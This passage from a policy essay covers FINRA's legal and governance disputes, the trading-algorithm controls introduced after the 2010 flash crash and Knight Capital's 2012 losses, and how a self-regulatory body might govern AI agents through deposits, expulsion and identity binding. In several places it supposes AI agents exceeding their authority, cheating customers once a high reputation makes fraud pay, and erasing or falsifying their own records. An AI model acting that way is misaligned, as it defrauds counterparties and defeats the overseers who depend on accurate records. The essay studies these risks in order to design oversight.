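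The horse racing law shows that a self-regulatory organization's legality can depend on whether its government supervisor has the power to change its rules. At first, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the policy was bad. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in November 2022 that this gave a private body too much power. A month later, Congress let the FTC change the rules itself, which satisfied the court on that point.

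The Authority's enforcement powers were harder to settle. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC still had too little control over the Authority's investigations and charges, while two other appeals courts upheld the system. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy program because a government agency made the final decisions. It then told all three appeals courts to reconsider their rulings in light of that decision.

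Alpine Securities brought a similar challenge against FINRA. FINRA accused Alpine of taking more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds, according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. A FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to stop charging unfair prices. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which automatically put the expulsion on hold but left the pricing order in force. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* notes that Alpine could have appealed the pricing order to the SEC but chose not to.

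FINRA then accused Alpine of violating the order and began a faster proceeding that could have ended in immediate expulsion. Alpine sued to stop the proceeding. It argued that FINRA was either a private body using government power without enough government control, or part of the government, in which case the Constitution required a different way of appointing its officials.

On November 22, 2024, the appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could continue its proceeding against Alpine but could not expel the firm until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. According to *Notice & Comment*, a blog on administrative law, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force Alpine to close its securities business, and a later win at the SEC could not undo the closure. The court did not decide whether FINRA's officials held their posts lawfully.

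Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding. He argued that the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions, and can only review the result. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* points out that Walker had taken a different view earlier in the same case, writing that the government controlled FINRA's activities "from start to finish".

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington ruled against Alpine and an affiliated broker, Scottsdale Capital Advisors. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that the firms had not adequately pleaded most of their constitutional claims. Howell held that their remaining claim, to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court.

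FINRA therefore kept nearly all its powers but can no longer close a firm immediately. The delay matters less if FINRA can restrain the firm in the meantime, as it did with the order on Alpine's prices. More challenges are coming. In a July 2026 brief supporting another opponent of FINRA, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argued that the Constitution "forbids privatizing the presidency".

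### Who should control the board?

FINRA's board has 12 seats for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect some of the industry governors. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee chooses.

Some critics think the industry has too little control over FINRA. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative research organization, argued that FINRA should not count as an SRO while the industry held only ten of its 23 board seats. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve an industry majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that the new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors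 and the chief executive, so the industry governors could win any vote by voting together. The largest would have ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive, who could produce a tie by voting with the public governors.

The proposal would also allow industry majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy. This may matter more than the extra board seats, since industry governors could then have the most say over who represents the public. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

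FINRA argues that the change would make the board more efficient, bring in more kinds of firms and make better use of industry expertise. It says the conflicts that led to the 1996 undertakings have largely disappeared because the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It also says that professional staff now decide whom to charge, that members have no part in judging cases, and that the SEC still supervises everything. FINRA has separately asked the SEC to release it from the undertaking on the makeup of its board and committees.

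The sale of Nasdaq did not address the NASD's other conflict of interest, dealers' control of its committees. FINRA's staff now protect enforcement from that kind of influence, but the board controls the organization's policies and budget. An industry majority on the board could weaken the rules without interfering in any enforcement case.

PIABA had raised concerns before the proposal. Its *FINRA Governance Review* pointed to the missing quotes on Nasdaq and called for public governors who would defend the public interest. A later statement, published by the financial news service Mondo Visione, questioned the board's independence and complained that the industry wins more than 70% of arbitration cases that reach a final decision. That figure is weak evidence of bias, because firms may settle the strongest claims against them before a decision. PIABA's members also earn their living by bringing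 such claims. But the concern about the board's independence doesn't depend on the win rate. DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts that a body serving its members will enforce too little unless it expects the government to step in.

An industry majority would therefore make FINRA more dependent on the SEC's vigilance. Cook told Congress that the SEC conducts more than 40 inspections and reviews of FINRA each year, so it has far more information than it had about the NASD in 1990. The change could also strengthen the constitutional objection, since brokers would hold a majority on a board that regulates their competitors, much as the coal producers did in 1936. FINRA's best answer would again be that the SEC has the final say. The public comment period on the proposal closed on December 4, 2026.

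## How do exchanges govern trading algorithms?

Automated trading is the closest precedent for governing AI agents, because exchanges have governed software that trades with other software for decades. Algorithms place most of the orders on large stock and futures exchanges. An algorithm can repeat a mistake thousands of times a second, and a disciplinary hearing months later can't undo the damage. Exchanges and their supervisors therefore also use controls that block an order or halt trading before anyone has decided who is at fault. Two accidents, in 2010 and 2012, led to many of these controls or exposed gaps in them.

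### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

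SEC and CFTC staff later found that high-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by placing more sell orders, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. Suppose volume is 10,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm sells 900. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the algorithm sells 3,600, even though there are no new buyers.

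At 2:45:28 a safeguard in CME's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Many stocks kept falling because trading firms' systems had shut off automatically and few buyers remained. About 14% of securities fell more than 10% below their 2:40 price, and some traded at a penny, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the US stock exchanges and FINRA. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. Exchanges and FINRA later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

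The exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow. Even a fall that large would not have triggered a halt, because the 10% rule stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

The fund's algorithm had worked as designed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market on the day of the crash by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, which is called spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. CME had a record of every order he sent it, but he was not charged until almost five years after the crash.

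### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had not used since 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician updated only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had never retested Power Peg after the move.

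When the market opened on August 1, orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which could not determine when to stop. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

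Several controls could have prevented or limited the accident. Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. The router did not compare the orders leaving it with the orders coming in. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. At the average pace of the accident, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

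Staff could see the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect the router. While searching for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The condition for obedience set out earlier, p × V > G, does little to explain a case like this, because Knight had nothing to gain from its poor controls and lost almost 40 times as much as the SEC made it pay. Even after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, Knight fixed only that problem and did not review its other controls. The threat of punishment may make members more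 careful, but some will still make mistakes, so there must also be controls that catch the resulting orders.

### Who writes and operates the controls

Private bodies wrote some of the main controls and government agencies wrote others. Exchanges and brokers do most of the work of running them.

| Control | Who wrote it | Who operates it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (US market access rule) | SEC | Brokers | Brokers connected to an exchange and, through them, their customers |
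| Price bands for single stocks | Exchanges and FINRA, with SEC approval | Exchanges and shared data processors | Everyone who trades US-listed stocks |
| Market-wide halts | Exchanges and FINRA, with SEC approval | Exchanges | Everyone who trades US stocks and stock options |
| Kill switches | Exchanges in the US; public authorities in the EU | Exchanges and trading firms | US members that opt in; algorithmic trading firms and trading venues in the EU |
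| Conformance tests | Exchanges, partly under EU rules | Exchanges and their members | Members that connect software to the exchange |
| Registration of designers | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA | Staff of FINRA's member firms |
| Tagging of algorithms | India's securities regulator | Indian exchanges and brokers | Brokers, their retail customers and sellers of algorithms |

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight in 2012. The rule requires a broker to check its own and its customers' orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's systems must reject any order that would take the customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, or that appears to be a duplicate or to have the wrong price or size. The chief executive has to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012,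 but because of a drafting error it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

Price bands stop a single stock from trading too far from its recent price. For most large US stocks, the band is 5% on either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can buy or sell below $38 or above $42. If the stock is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists it pauses trading in it for five minutes. Trading in all stocks stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

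A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. US exchanges began offering kill switches after Knight's losses, mostly as an option, while EU rules have required them since 2018. Unless the switch is tied to an automatic limit, someone has to decide to use it. Even with a kill switch, Knight's staff might have hesitated, since they spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause.

Conformance tests check whether a member's software and the exchange's system handle each other's messages correctly. They probably would not have caught Power Peg, because the orders it sent were valid. US markets also rehearse market-wide halts four times a year. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended requiring the most important trading firms to take part at least once a year.

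Since 2017 FINRA has required people who design trading algorithms at its member firms, or who supervise that work, to pass an exam and register as securities traders. FINRA can then discipline them individually. The rule doesn't cover engineers at an outside software company.

In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India published rules for retail investors who trade through algorithms. The rules became mandatory for all brokers in April 2026. The exchange gives each registered algorithm an identifier that goes on every order, so the exchange can trace a problem to one algorithm and shut off only that one. Companies that sell algorithms must register with the exchanges, and brokers are responsible for the orders that pass through them. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if they trade faster than a set threshold.

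India also regulates algorithms differently depending on whether users can see how they work. If the logic is hidden, the seller has to register as a research analyst, keep a report explaining the algorithm, and re-register the algorithm whenever its logic changes.

### Do halts calm a market?

The best evidence for halts comes from March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, triggering a halt each time. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group found that all four halts worked as intended. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities, price quotes became less volatile after trading resumed, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end.

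However, the exchanges and FINRA were judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms. They also couldn't observe whether prices would have settled down without a halt.

A well-known worry is that a halt can cause the fall it is supposed to stop. If traders expect trading to halt at a 7% loss, some will rush to sell at 5% or 6%, which is called the magnet effect. The working group concluded that the evidence did not support this, pointing out that the index fell further after each halt but never reached the next trigger, at 13%. This suggests that the 13% trigger didn't pull prices down, but it is little evidence about the 7% trigger, which the index reached all four times. On three of those days it did so within six minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to rush. On March 11 the index fell 6.07% without reaching 7%, but that is only one case.

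*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found a magnet effect by modeling the same market with and without a circuit breaker. As prices approach the trigger, trading surges and volatility rises sharply, and the higher volatility makes a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of real market data supported these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, having a circuit breaker also tends to lower share prices in the model.

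In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on January 4 and again on January 7, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

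The United States had made a similar mistake. On October 27, 1997, the Dow's fall triggered a 30-minute halt at 2:36 p.m., and 24 minutes after trading resumed, a second trigger closed the market for the day. The triggers were only 200 points apart, less than 3% of the index, and the working group reports a consensus that they were too low. Traders who expect the market to close for the day soon after it reopens have good reason to sell at once. Today's American triggers are six or seven percentage points apart, and the first two stop trading for only 15 minutes. The magnet effect is probably real, but its strength seems to depend on how long a halt lasts and how near the next trigger is.

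Price bands can also cause trouble when they halt trading in some products but not others. On August 24, 2015, they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 US stocks and funds. Some exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not value a fund while some of those shares were not trading.

### What does FINRA say about AI agents?

FINRA's public guidance shows no special rules for AI agents, but FINRA expects the brokers it oversees to apply existing rules to them. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, who runs FINRA's regulatory operations, drew on talks with member firms to list six types of agent they were exploring. These included agents that talk to customers, agents that look for fraud or suspicious trades, and agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member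 firms' feedback* (2026) dated his post to January 27, 2026, and noted that no formal rule changes had appeared yet.

Ruppert warned that agents may exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or harm investors by pursuing a badly designed goal, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. FINRA's rules are meant to be "technology neutral", so a firm remains responsible when it hands a task to an agent.

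Pre-trade limits and price bands do much to govern an AI agent that trades shares, because they apply to every order, whether a language model or a simple formula produced it. They do not help with an agent that gives a customer bad advice, because it may never send an order. The firm then has to rely on supervising the agent, which is harder.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that financial firms usually check models on the assumption that the models won't change. A firm tests a model before using it and reviews it from time to time, but an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same situation or change as it learns. The paper proposes continuous checks at four levels: software beside each model that can block an action within milliseconds, controls across the whole firm, monitoring agents run by regulators, and independent auditors.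 The regulators' agents would look for patterns across firms that no single firm could see. The system is only a design, and it would require competing firms to share data.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between algorithms that follow fixed rules and agents that adapt their strategies. It warns that connected agents at different institutions may behave alike and destabilize the market. Algorithms don't have to be advanced AI to do this. In the flash crash, fairly simple ones reacted to one another's trades, and many shut down at about the same time.

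### How far does the analogy go?

Pre-trade limits are the easiest control to copy. In the server purchase described earlier, the buyer's agent overspent because nothing checked its new limit before the deal closed. Knight made a similar mistake when it set a limit but did not connect it to the router. A payment company or marketplace could take the broker's role by checking the current limit when an agent commits money, using software the agent can't change.

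This works because a payment, like an order on an exchange, has a standard format. An order states what to buy or sell, how much and usually at what price, so a computer can check it against a limit almost instantly. But agents often negotiate in ordinary language. If a sales agent offers "the usual discount if you also take last year's model", software has to interpret that sentence before it can decide whether the offer breaks a rule. A marketplace could make deals checkable by requiring agents to put their final terms into a standard form, but it would still have trouble detecting a lie told earlier in the conversation.

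Price bands are set around a recent market price, so they could work for goods that many agents trade in identical form, such as an hour of computing time on a particular chip. A custom software project or a consulting contract has no such price, and a marketplace that guessed at one might block reasonable deals.

Halting trading by AI agents is hard because they trade on many platforms. American stock trading is also spread across many exchanges, but these have agreed to halt together based on the same index. In March 2020, CME did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages, so its staff joined a conference call and stopped trading by hand. They did so about a minute after each trigger, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. Platforms for AI agents have no common trigger or conference call. If one platform paused trading, agents could move to another, and the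 halt might only hide the problem.

A pause can also do more damage to an agent's work than to a share sale. A share trade is complete in itself, but an agent halted while arranging a shipment may have paid for the goods and not yet booked the truck, leaving its operator with no way to move them. A sensible kill switch for agents would therefore block new commitments but let agents finish or safely cancel existing ones. Each platform would have to define what that means for the tasks it handles.

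Identifiers like India's would help any marketplace trace a problem to one agent. The difficulty is deciding when an agent has changed enough to need a new registration. An operator can change an agent's behavior by rewriting a few sentences of instructions, and a developer can change thousands of agents at once by updating the model they run on. Under a rule as strict as India's for hidden logic, operators might have to re-register their agents every few weeks. A marketplace could instead record the operator, the model version and the date of the last change, and require new tests only after a major update.

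Exchanges probably see more than any agent platform will, but each exchange sees only the orders sent to it. After the flash crash, the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA to build a shared record of orders across the US stock market. They could build it because nearly every order already passed through a registered broker or an exchange. Some agents deal in open environments that have no such gatekeeper, so there is no obvious place to put a limit or a kill switch.

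## Who would be the members, and can an AI agent be expelled?

The members of an SRO for agents should mainly be the operators, because they can pay penalties and courts can usually reach them. The SRO could also block a particular agent, but that would be a weak punishment, since the operator could start a copy under another name within minutes. Operators can change names too, so the SRO would have to verify their identities, hold a deposit from them, or both.

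### Four candidates for membership

In the server purchase described earlier, an SRO could have signed up the company that trained the model, the company that ran the purchasing agent, the marketplace where the two agents met, or the agent itself.

| Candidate | What it controls | What it can lose | Can a court reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and, if it hosts the model, who can use it | Customers and reputation | Usually, if it has offices or assets in the country |
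| Operator | The agent's instructions, tools and spending limits | A deposit, access to marketplaces, its business reputation | Usually, if someone knows who and where it is |
| Marketplace | Entry, records of deals and often payment | Users and fees | Usually, if it has offices or assets in the country |
| Agent | Its own moves during a deal | Nothing of its own under current law | No |

A developer can retrain a model or close a customer's account, but it usually can't see both sides of a deal. Expelling the developer would also shut out every honest operator that uses its model. A marketplace sees far more, but it earns fees from the traders it would have to expel. The NASD had a similar conflict when it owned Nasdaq. Marketplaces are therefore better suited to carrying out an SRO's decisions than to making all of them.

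The operator chooses what the agent tries to do and keeps the profit from a dishonest deal, so a penalty on the operator falls on whoever gained. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule that every agent making contracts must have a registered person or company that answers for everything the agent does. They point out that courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, which is an obstacle to such a rule. An SRO could partly get around this obstacle by having its members agree by contract to honor their agents' deals and pay for any breaches, including ones they did not foresee.

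Membership would suit companies better than the individuals who may one day run shopping agents, because few of those individuals would want to study a rulebook or attend a hearing. Securities markets solve this problem with brokers, who belong to the exchange and are responsible for their customers' orders. A firm that sells ready-made agents could likewise join and take responsibility for its customers, which would give it a reason to check them.

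Hadfield and Koh also discuss making the agent itself accountable. Lawmakers could treat agents as legal persons, as they do corporations, so that a supplier could sue the purchasing agent directly. The agent would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. This might work for an agent that runs a business and holds a large balance, but an operator could keep the balance low and start another agent after a lawsuit.

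### What exactly would the SRO expel?

Unlike an expelled broker, an expelled agent can be copied, and it isn't obvious what the SRO should ban. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate four things people mean by an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it, the process running on a computer, and the authority a person or organization has given it.

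Banning the model would punish everyone who uses it. An operator could get around a ban on the configured agent by rewriting a few lines of its instructions, and around a ban on the running process by restarting it. A ban on the authority behind the agent, which in practice means expelling the operator, would last longer because that authority comes from a person or organization with legal standing.

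Blocking a single agent can still stop harm quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts such as the signature of its current code and model. The system would check these facts at every critical operation, so security staff could isolate an agent that an attacker had altered. But a short-lived identity can't build up a record, so the SRO would have to keep the record under the operator's name.

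### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

Whitewashing was a problem online long before AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group of strangers who meet in random pairs each round. As in Milgrom and colleagues' model, honest partners earn 1 each and a cheat earns more, here 2, at the victim's expense. After each round, some people leave and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up what a name has done, but not who is behind it.

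If names are permanent, people can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so almost nobody cheats on purpose. This stops working when new names are free, because a cheater can collect the payoff of 2, drop the name and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

The group can restore cooperation by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick describe an arrangement called "paying your dues", in which newcomers must cooperate with established members, who cheat them just often enough to make starting over unattractive. Real markets have milder versions. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping, but ship to an established buyer at once.

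Honest newcomers are subject to these dues too. If people stay for ten rounds on average, the group earns about 5% less than it could have with permanent names. If they stay for only four, the loss is about 14%, so markets where agents come and go quickly would probably lose more. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes. For example, everyone could trust newcomers and stop cooperating if anyone cheated, but then a single mistake would end all cooperation.

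### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Every deal in Friedman and Resnick's model is the same size. In a real market, a seller with a better reputation gets more business, and so has more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, built a model around this problem. An agent's business depends on its rating and on how long a track record supports that rating. In each round the agent has two options:

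- It can work honestly, earning a fee on the business it handles. It also chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its future rating.
- It can cheat once, taking a much larger share of the money that customers have entrusted to it. It then pays any re-entry cost and continues with a damaged record or a nearly blank one.

The agent compares what it would gain now by cheating with the future business it would lose. A better reputation raises both amounts, so it can make the agent either more honest or less.

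In the paper's standard settings, the honest fee is 6% of the agent's business and a cheat can take 70%, so an agent that handles $10,000 a round can earn $600 honestly or steal $7,000. Suppose it values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. An endless stream of $600 fees is then worth $6,000, which is $1,000 less than it could steal. If its business doubles, the gap grows to $2,000. A fixed re-entry cost of $1,500 would therefore keep the smaller agent honest but not the larger one.

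If the agent values a dollar earned next round at 95 cents, perhaps because customers arrive more often, the $600 fees are worth $12,000. In that case, a growing business gives it more reason to stay honest. This arithmetic leaves out the cost of quality and the small income available after a restart, and it applies when reputations change slowly. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer and found that when reputations changed faster, the pattern did not hold for some combinations of rating and track record.

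Gatta and colleagues also compared two penalties for cheating. In one, the agent had to start again from almost nothing, and in the other, it kept its name and part of its record. Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations under the first penalty. An SRO that averages a proven fraud in with thousands of good reviews therefore makes fraud more attractive. In the model, however, the cheat can always return. Barring the operator permanently would be a stronger penalty than either of these.

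Stakes, which are deposits that a cheat forfeits, also helped. In one set of simulations, raising the stake from nothing toward 30% of the agent's business eventually eliminated every situation in which cheating paid. But stakes tie up money, which makes honest work less profitable, and in the model honest agents then spend less on quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise setting the stake no higher than necessary.

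The results come only from theory and simulation, and the model assumes that an agent that cheats always loses its stake. Still, they give marketplaces a reason to be careful with high ratings.

### How large a deposit?

An SRO doesn't catch every cheat, so the deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating. Under the earlier condition, p × V > G, a member obeys if the chance of expulsion times the value of membership exceeds the gain from cheating. If an operator can return under a new name, it loses only R, the cost of re-entry, which includes rebuilding its reputation. With a forfeitable deposit, D, the condition becomes

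p × (D + R) > G

Suppose a supplier can gain $10,000 by taking payment for servers it never ships. The SRO has a 25% chance of catching it, and returning under a new name would cost $500. The deposit and re-entry cost must total at least $40,000, because a 25% chance of losing that amount offsets the $10,000 gain. The supplier must deposit at least $39,500, almost four times what it could steal.

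Better detection would sharply reduce the deposit needed. If the SRO caught half of such frauds, $19,500 would be enough, and if it caught 80%, $12,000 would be. Recovering the stolen $10,000 from suppliers it catches would also help, but if a supplier has emptied its accounts and disappeared, the SRO can take only the deposit.

The deposit must also cover every agent the operator runs. If a supplier runs 100 agents behind a single deposit of $39,500, all of them could cheat on the same day and gain $1 million in total, while the supplier's expected loss would still be only about $10,000. The SRO must also hold the deposit until customers have had time to discover a fraud, or the supplier could withdraw it first.

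An SRO has less need for deposits when it can enforce a ban. If it could keep the supplier out permanently, and membership were worth more than $40,000 to the supplier, the threat of expulsion would be enough without a deposit. The SRO can therefore spend more on checking identities or require larger deposits from its members.

### Keeping out cheats without keeping out newcomers

A startup with an honest sales agent may not have $39,500 to spare. Friedman and Resnick found the same difficulty with entry fees. In their example, some participants are so rich that a fee hurts them only a hundredth as much as the others. A fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating drives the poor away.

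Even a free sign-up can keep useful people out. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, published by the Community Data Science Collective, reports that introducing an account requirement on 136 wikis reduced poor contributions but reduced good ones by much more. Businesses have more reason to put up with paperwork than volunteers do, so the effect on agent markets might be smaller.

A deposit is fairer than a fee because honest members get it back. If the supplier could otherwise earn 5% on its money, a deposit of $39,500 costs it about $2,000 a year. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit requires a central authority to decide who has broken the rules, which many internet users of the time would have distrusted. An SRO would already have a disciplinary process for deciding this.

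The SRO could also limit how much a new member can steal. If it capped a newcomer's orders so that cheating could gain at most $500, the required deposit would fall to $1,500 at the same 25% chance of detection. This is a form of paying dues, since the newcomer accepts less business for a while. But Gatta and colleagues' results suggest that the SRO shouldn't raise the cap just because the newcomer has behaved well so far. It should require a larger deposit as the cap rises, or confirm that the operator has more to lose.

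### Tying agents to their operators

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) proposes several systems that an SRO could use to track its members. Identity binding verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. An agent ID labels one running copy of an agent and can list its certificates, which are claims that others can check, such as which tools the agent can use. The ID could also link the agent to any helper agents it creates.

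An SRO could attract dishonest operators if membership gave them a badge without real scrutiny. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem with TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it had not.

They expect online platforms to drive adoption of identity binding, partly because platforms lose money to fake accounts. One man defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating many accounts to stream them. However, binding an agent to a company isn't enough if the owner can close that company and register another. FINRA could bar Eric Smith because the law let it punish the person who controlled a member firm. An SRO without such a law would have to get owners and managers to sign its membership agreement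 as individuals.

Linking agents to people also threatens privacy. An agent's requests may reveal that its user is ill or looking for another job. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) warns that a common identifier could let different services combine such details. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

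Friedman and Resnick had proposed a stricter version, in which an intermediary checks each person's real identity and issues only one pseudonym per person for each market. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary approve the pseudonym without seeing it, much like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other traders learn that the pseudonym is the holder's only one in that market, but not whose it is. An SRO could then expel the pseudonym and know that its owner had no other to use there. But the SRO would need the owner's name to sue, so complete secrecy suits small deals better than large ones.

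Someone also has to decide what stays on an agent's record. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, and note that erasing old records sometimes helps a market. They also warn that agents may be able to erase or falsify records themselves, so the SRO has a reason to keep its own copy. If operators could sell agents along with their ratings, a cheat could buy a good reputation.

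### Identity standards in late 2026

The technical standards for this are incomplete. NIST, the US standards agency, wants each agent to have its own identifier, bound to the user or system that operates it. In February 2026, its cybersecurity center was still asking what information an identifier should contain (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). The agency published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

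Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April and found that none covered an agent's identity from creation to retirement. Engineers have good methods for proving which program is running. OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, can also show that a user has given an agent permission to act, but it doesn't work well when agents pass that permission along a chain. If a purchasing agent hires a shipping agent, which hires a third agent to book a truck, the trucking company may be unable to confirm that the original buyer authorized the booking.

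A survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite found that only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If ten agents use one key, a marketplace can't tell which of them broke a rule, though it may still know which company to charge.

Flanagan reported that by December, engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic standards, were still discussing whether an identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it. An SRO could start before this is settled, because it mainly needs to know which operator is responsible. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that links an agent to its operator by checking the operator's biometrics and producing a cryptographic proof of the code the agent is running.

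There are also signs that established identity organizations will help. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that they include GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers. Even with better identifiers, marketplaces would still have to agree to keep a shared list of expelled operators and to honor one another's expulsions.

### Agents outside the system

Some operators won't want to join. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't switch it off for a user who misbehaves. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, shows how widely people can spread agents without a central operator. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that individuals and organizations run OpenClaw agents on their own or rented computers, and that researchers found more than 135,000 copies exposed to the internet in 82 countries. Chan and colleagues warn that certifying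 developers and cloud companies may achieve little if many people modify and run their own agents.

Outsiders can still hurt members, as New York's trust companies did in the panic of 1907. An SRO for agents could copy the National Futures Association and forbid its members to deal with outsiders who ought to belong. The ban would put strong pressure on outsiders to join once most good customers were members, but very little before then. It would also invite antitrust suits unless a government agency supervised the SRO.

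A milder rule would let members deal with outsiders only through escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the work is done. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. The client pays into escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator releases the money or refunds it. Escrow protects the buyer without identifying the seller, but it depends on an honest evaluator and can't undo a leak of confidential data.

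Foreign operators are less of a problem if the SRO already holds their deposits, because it can take the money under the membership agreement without asking a foreign court to seize assets. Claims larger than the deposit are harder to collect, so the SRO could require larger deposits from operators in countries whose courts are unlikely to help.

For operators who refuse to join, the SRO would need help from companies they depend on:

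- **Marketplaces** have the most influence, because they control access to customers and can see the deals. They could require membership as a condition of entry. An operator that can find the same customers elsewhere has little to fear from this.
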